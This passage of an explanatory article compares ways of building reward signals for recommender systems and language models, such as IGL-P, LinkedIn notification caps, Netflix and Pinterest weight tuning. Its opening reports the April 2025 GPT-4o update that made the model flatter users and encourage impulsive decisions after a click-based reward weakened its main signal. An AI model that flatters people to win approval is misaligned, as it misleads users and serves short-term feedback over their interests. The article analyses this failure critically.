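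ChatGPT had a related problem in April 2025, when an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery. Because the changes were released together, the episode doesn't show how much of the flattery the click-based signal caused.

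Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI trusted its trials with a small number of users, which had looked good. Its first statement about the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

Learning each user's feedback style would probably not have prevented this. If people sincerely like flattery when they read it, a model that interprets their clicks correctly will still reward flattery. Better feedback models reduce errors in interpreting people's judgements, but they still learn from judgements that people would later regret.

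### A simulation with readers of five news outlets

Maghakian and colleagues tested whether a learned reward would serve people more evenly than rewards like Facebook's. They built a simulation from posts that ABC News, CBS News, CNN, Fox News and *The New York Times* published on Facebook between May and November 2016. Each outlet's readers formed one group, and a recommender chose posts for them. One version maximised emoji reactions and another maximised comments. A third used IGL-P, which infers what a user's signals mean from how strongly those signals depend on the item shown.

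IGL-P learned to satisfy all five groups of simulated readers, but both of the Facebook-style rewards failed some groups badly. CBS and CNN readers expressed dissatisfaction through many of the emoji, so the recommender that maximised emoji showed them posts they disliked. The recommender that maximised comments worked well for CBS readers, but showed readers of ABC, Fox and *The New York Times* posts they disliked.

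Nobody had recorded how the real readers felt, so the researchers constructed the true satisfaction. They labeled a group's experience of each post as positive, neutral or negative, using the post's reaction counts and a numerical description of its outlet. They then generated signals at random, with probabilities that depended only on the reader's group and this label, which is exactly the kind of feedback IGL-P assumes. The simulation therefore shows what happens when the assumption holds, but not whether it holds for real news readers.

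The comparison also gave IGL-P an advantage. The researchers gave IGL-P the information that an angry reaction was a negative signal, while the recommender that maximised emoji counted anger as a success. The experiment didn't include a fixed formula that subtracted points for anger, which would have used the same information.

A developer could also have written five formulas, one for each outlet's readers. If well chosen, these might have done as well as IGL-P, because all the simulated readers in a group used signals with the same probabilities. The results support adjusting for groups that differ, but can't show a benefit from adjusting for individuals.

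### A test on image recommendations

Maghakian and colleagues also tested IGL-P on millions of recorded interactions with a product that recommends images. Microsoft Research's *Inferring rewards through interaction* identifies the product as Windows Spotlight. Users could click, like, dislike or do nothing. The existing system used a reward that engineers had built by hand from several signals.

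The table gives the rate of each signal relative to a baseline, with 95% intervals. A value of 1 means no difference.

| Comparison | Clicks | Likes | Dislikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGL-P against the hand-designed reward | 1.067 (0.999 to 1.152) | 1.029 (0.985 to 1.054) | 1.072 (0.751 to 1.274) |
| IGL-P without a negative signal against the hand-designed reward | 1.005 (0.926 to 1.091) | 0.949 (0.914 to 0.988) | 1.337 (1.141 to 1.557) |
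| IGL-P against a reward for clicks only | 1.010 (1.000 to 1.020) | 1.026 (1.006 to 1.049) | 0.918 (0.890 to 0.955) |

In their table's caption, the researchers describe the first row as showing that IGL-P is equivalent to the hand-designed reward. In their discussion, they write that IGL-P "outperforms" it, a claim that Microsoft Research repeats. In slides for a 2023 conference, Maghakian and colleagues instead say that IGL-P matched the existing system on positive signals and beat it on negative ones.

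The intervals are too wide to establish any of these differences. For dislikes, the interval runs from 25% fewer with IGL-P than with the hand-designed reward to 27% more, with a best estimate of 7% more. The data are consistent with a useful improvement in clicks or with no improvement. According to the slides, the existing system had trained on significantly more data. If so, the result is encouraging mainly because IGL-P came close to the existing system without anyone tuning a formula.

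IGL-P has a clearer advantage over rewarding clicks alone, although it is unclear which system was the baseline. According to the caption, the figures are relative to the click-only system. But the same table lists a click-only system with 1.311 times as many dislikes as the baseline, and a system compared with itself should score 1. The baseline may again have been the existing product. If so, IGL-P had about 8% fewer dislikes than the hand-designed reward during this period, which would support the claim that IGL-P outperforms it, and 30% fewer than the click-only system. The two sets of figures come from different dates, so they need not agree.

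None of the figures measures satisfaction directly. The researchers counted more clicks and likes as good and more dislikes as bad, the kind of fixed interpretation IGL-P is meant to replace. They also report only averages over all users, so the test can't show whether people with unusual habits were better off.

Both baselines use one formula for everyone. The results therefore leave open whether a learned reward would beat separate hand-designed formulas for different groups.

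### A separate formula for each group

No published experiment appears to compare learned personal rewards with a separate hand-designed reward for each group. In the nearest test, Tu, Basu and colleagues (2019) compared ways of setting the maximum number of notifications a LinkedIn member could receive in a day (*Personalized Treatment Selection using Causal Heterogeneity*).

The old system had one cap for everyone. For the hand-designed alternative, the researchers grouped members by whether they visited daily, weekly, monthly or hardly ever, and chose a cap for each group. They tried a generous set of caps and a stricter one. For the learned alternative, they used data from two weeks of randomly assigned caps to find groups of members who responded differently, then calculated which cap suited each group.

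| Change from a single cap | Learned groups and caps | Hand-chosen groups, generous caps | Hand-chosen groups, stricter caps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | +1.39% | +1.31% | +0.54% |
| Notifications sent | +1.64% | +6.62% | +3.07% |
| Click-through rate on notifications | −1.24% | −1.73% | −1.18% |
| Notifications switched off | No significant change | +9.23% | No significant change |

Hand-chosen groups increased visits compared with a single cap, and the learned groups offered a better balance. The generous caps raised visits almost as much, but caused many more people to switch notifications off. Part of the learned system's advantage may come from its additional data on members' profiles, networks and past activity. Most importantly, the comparison is between ways of setting caps, not rewards. The LinkedIn system had to predict how members would respond, but the researchers had decided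 in advance that more visits were good.

A system can also learn a separate reward for each group of users. *Towards Learning Reward Functions from User Interactions* (Li and de Rijke, 2017) did this for children and adults visiting an archaeological museum. It applied inverse reinforcement learning to the order in which visitors looked at objects on eight topics and how long they spent on each. Of about 21,000 recorded sessions, only 4,694 had both some interaction and the necessary personal information, such as age. Of these, 1,135 were by children and 3,559 by adults.

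The differences between groups in their results are easy to misread. The weight for objects about death was 0.51 higher for children, which the researchers attribute to curiosity about scary things. But children's weights were higher for seven of the eight topics, and 0.36 higher on average. For visits of a given length, adding the same amount to every topic's weight doesn't change which visit is best, so the average difference may mean nothing. After subtracting that average, children's weight for death is only 0.15 higher, and the two groups hardly differ on trade. A clear difference remains for objects about armies, which adults preferred. The paper gives no margins of error, and it doesn't compare the learned rewards with a hand-designed one or with a single reward for all visitors.

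Li and de Rijke note that this method requires predefined groups and a small number of user characteristics. Five age bands, ten languages and four levels of experience would already make 200 groups, with an average of about 23 of the museum's usable sessions in each.

Small effects are hard to estimate precisely even with a very large user base. *Policy Learning with Weak Signals* (Koch, Chou and colleagues, 2026) analysed two experiments at Netflix. In one, the company changed its recommender's training weights to emphasise newer titles. The researchers divided about 20 million users into 100 groups by predicted engagement and length of subscription. The groups averaged roughly 200,000 people, but the estimated effects were still very noisy.

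Koch and colleagues therefore combined evidence from neighbouring groups, such as people with similar engagement who had subscribed for slightly longer. They found that the change worked better for highly engaged people with newer subscriptions. Applying the change only to groups where the combined evidence favoured it led to significantly higher engagement than applying it to everyone or to no one.

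A simulation by the same researchers shows why they combined groups. When they used only each group's own data to decide for 100 groups, they chose wrongly for 45% of them, hardly better than tossing a coin, and got only 14% of the possible benefit. The best method that shared evidence between neighbouring groups got 46%. Sharing relies on similar groups responding similarly. Koch and colleagues prove that without some such link, no method is guaranteed to approach the best choices as more groups of the same size join the experiment.

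These were small effects on a measure of engagement. Developers would need far less data to notice that one group uses a button in the opposite way from everyone else.

### Hand-designed rewards with learned parts

Developers can keep a formula they understand and use machine learning to set some of its numbers. Pinterest, where people save and share images, does this on its home page. Its system predicts how likely a person is to respond to each image in various ways, multiplies each prediction by a weight, and ranks the images by the total. *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) keeps this formula but lets a learned model choose two of the weights for each request, one for saving an image and the other for viewing related images.

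The model can choose from seven values for each weight, which makes 49 combinations. To train it, Pinterest used random combinations for up to 1.25% of requests. The model learned to predict how often each combination led to a save or a related view, given the user's history and circumstances such as the time and device. It then picks the combination with the highest value of

α × P(related view) + (1 − α) × P(save)

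where the developers choose α. They can therefore change the balance between the two goals without training the model again.

Zhou and colleagues also tested fixed weights equal to the model's averages, to check whether adapting the weights mattered. The fixed weights reduced saves by 0.24% compared with the old weights, while the adaptive ones increased them by 0.12%. Successful sessions (those with at least one important positive action) rose by 0.02% with fixed weights and 0.11% with adaptive ones. The adaptive weights' gains are small, but they don't seem to come from a better choice of fixed weights.

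Zhou and colleagues then tried separate values of α for three hand-defined groups: people who often saved images, other regular users and everyone else. This was not obviously better than using a single value. With a single α of 0.24, saves rose by 0.66%, related views by 0.30% and successful sessions by 0.13%. With group values meant to balance the two goals, the gains were 0.36%, 0.28% and 0.02%. The learned weights already varied from request to request, so grouping users may have added little.

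Predictions for the least active group were also poor. Past records suggested that the balanced setting would increase this group's saves by 3.12%, but in the live test they fell by 1.42%.

Pinterest's model learns how to get saves and related views, but not what they mean. If someone saves everything out of habit, the formula still counts each save as a success. Learned weights can also serve the company more than the user. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Ranking Utility Tuning in the Ad Recommender System* (2025) describes Pinterest's advertising system, in which the learned minimum price for an ad tended to be higher for users who had more often bought something after clicking, and who are therefore more valuable to advertisers.

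Calibration of feedback style needs a different kind of learned part. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) keeps a running average and standard deviation of the rewards for each group of users with similar preferences. When it trains a language model, it converts each new reward to

(reward − group's average) / group's standard deviation

Suppose one group's rewards average 40 with a standard deviation of 10, and another's average 80 with a standard deviation of 5. After subtracting each group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, a reward of 50 from the first group and a reward of 85 from the second both become 1, so neither group dominates training because of its reward scale. But this also hides real differences between the groups. If the model has served the first group badly, a slightly less bad answer for that group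 gets the same normalized reward as a very good answer for the second.

A developer could start every user on the hand-designed formula, then use partial pooling to adjust it gradually toward each user's own data. Suppose the formula gives −1 for a skip, but one user's answers to occasional satisfaction surveys suggest that their skips mean nothing. With the same ratio of noise to individual variation as in the earlier scoring example, the system would value this user's skips at −0.5 after four answers and −0.1 after 36. The developer could also prevent the value of a dislike from ever becoming positive. This would avoid a complete reversal for most people but misread anyone who uses the button backwards.

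IGL-P is partly hand-designed, because developers have to choose its negative signal. This signal matters a lot, since on Windows Spotlight, IGL-P without it produced about a third more dislikes than the hand-designed reward. The angry reaction from the news simulation would be a risky choice with real readers, who might press it because an article's subject angers them, just as they might press "sad" on the earthquake story.

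### Choosing between the options

The options fail different people and need different kinds of maintenance.

| | One formula for everyone | One formula for each group | Learned reward for each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information needed about a user | None | Which group the user belongs to | A feedback history, or characteristics that predict style |
| Users most at risk | Anyone who uses signals unusually | People unlike the rest of their group | People who give little feedback |
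| How to check it | Read the formula | Read and compare the formulas | Test it on cases with known answers |
| After the product changes | Revise one formula | Revise every formula | Collect new feedback and retrain |

Groups are useful only if membership predicts how people give feedback, and demographic groups often predict it poorly. Raj's estimates for PRISM imply that a single score from a person, for an answer of known quality, would predict how generously they score better than their gender does. A grouping that explained half the variation in generosity would predict it about as well as five such scores. Groups based on behaviour, such as how often someone has pressed "like", may do better, but people move between them as their habits change.

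Hand-designed rewards are easier to audit than learned ones. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, reports that in the ranking code Twitter published, a reply counted as much as 27 retweets, and a reply that the author answered counted as much as 75. It also notes that the code left out important details, including the weights of the underlying models. Even so, anybody could argue about whether a reply deserved so many points. Facebook's employees could likewise point to the weight on anger and ask for a lower one. With a learned reward, they would first have had to discover that the system valued angry reactions for some users.

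Readable formulas can still behave unexpectedly. Facebook tried to demote harmful posts by halving their scores, but some posts had scores as high as a billion and stayed at the top of people's feeds.

Fixed formulas also go out of date. Zhou and colleagues point out that Pinterest retrains its prediction models often but may leave the weights unchanged for long periods, so weights that suited an old model can be wrong for the new one. Changing them by hand takes weeks or months of analysis and live tests, and separate formulas for ten groups could require ten times as many decisions. A learned reward can adapt with less manual work, but only if the new feedback still meets its assumptions. If publishers learn which posts provoke the signals a system rewards, retraining may strengthen those publishers' influence.

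Learning a reward takes extra engineering work. Tu and colleagues built only one of their proposed methods for the live test because the software and experiments were expensive. Pinterest has to show some users randomly weighted results to collect training data, and it keeps the old fixed weights ready in case the learned model fails or responds too slowly.

For a new product with little feedback, one simple formula is usually best, preferably one that relies on explicit signals and gives little weight to ambiguous ones. Separate formulas are worth writing when a known group clearly uses a signal differently, as experienced dog trainers do with silence. Learned calibration becomes more attractive once many users have long records and the developers can ask some of them whether they were satisfied. The developers can also use those answers to check whether the calibration works better than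 the formula it replaces.
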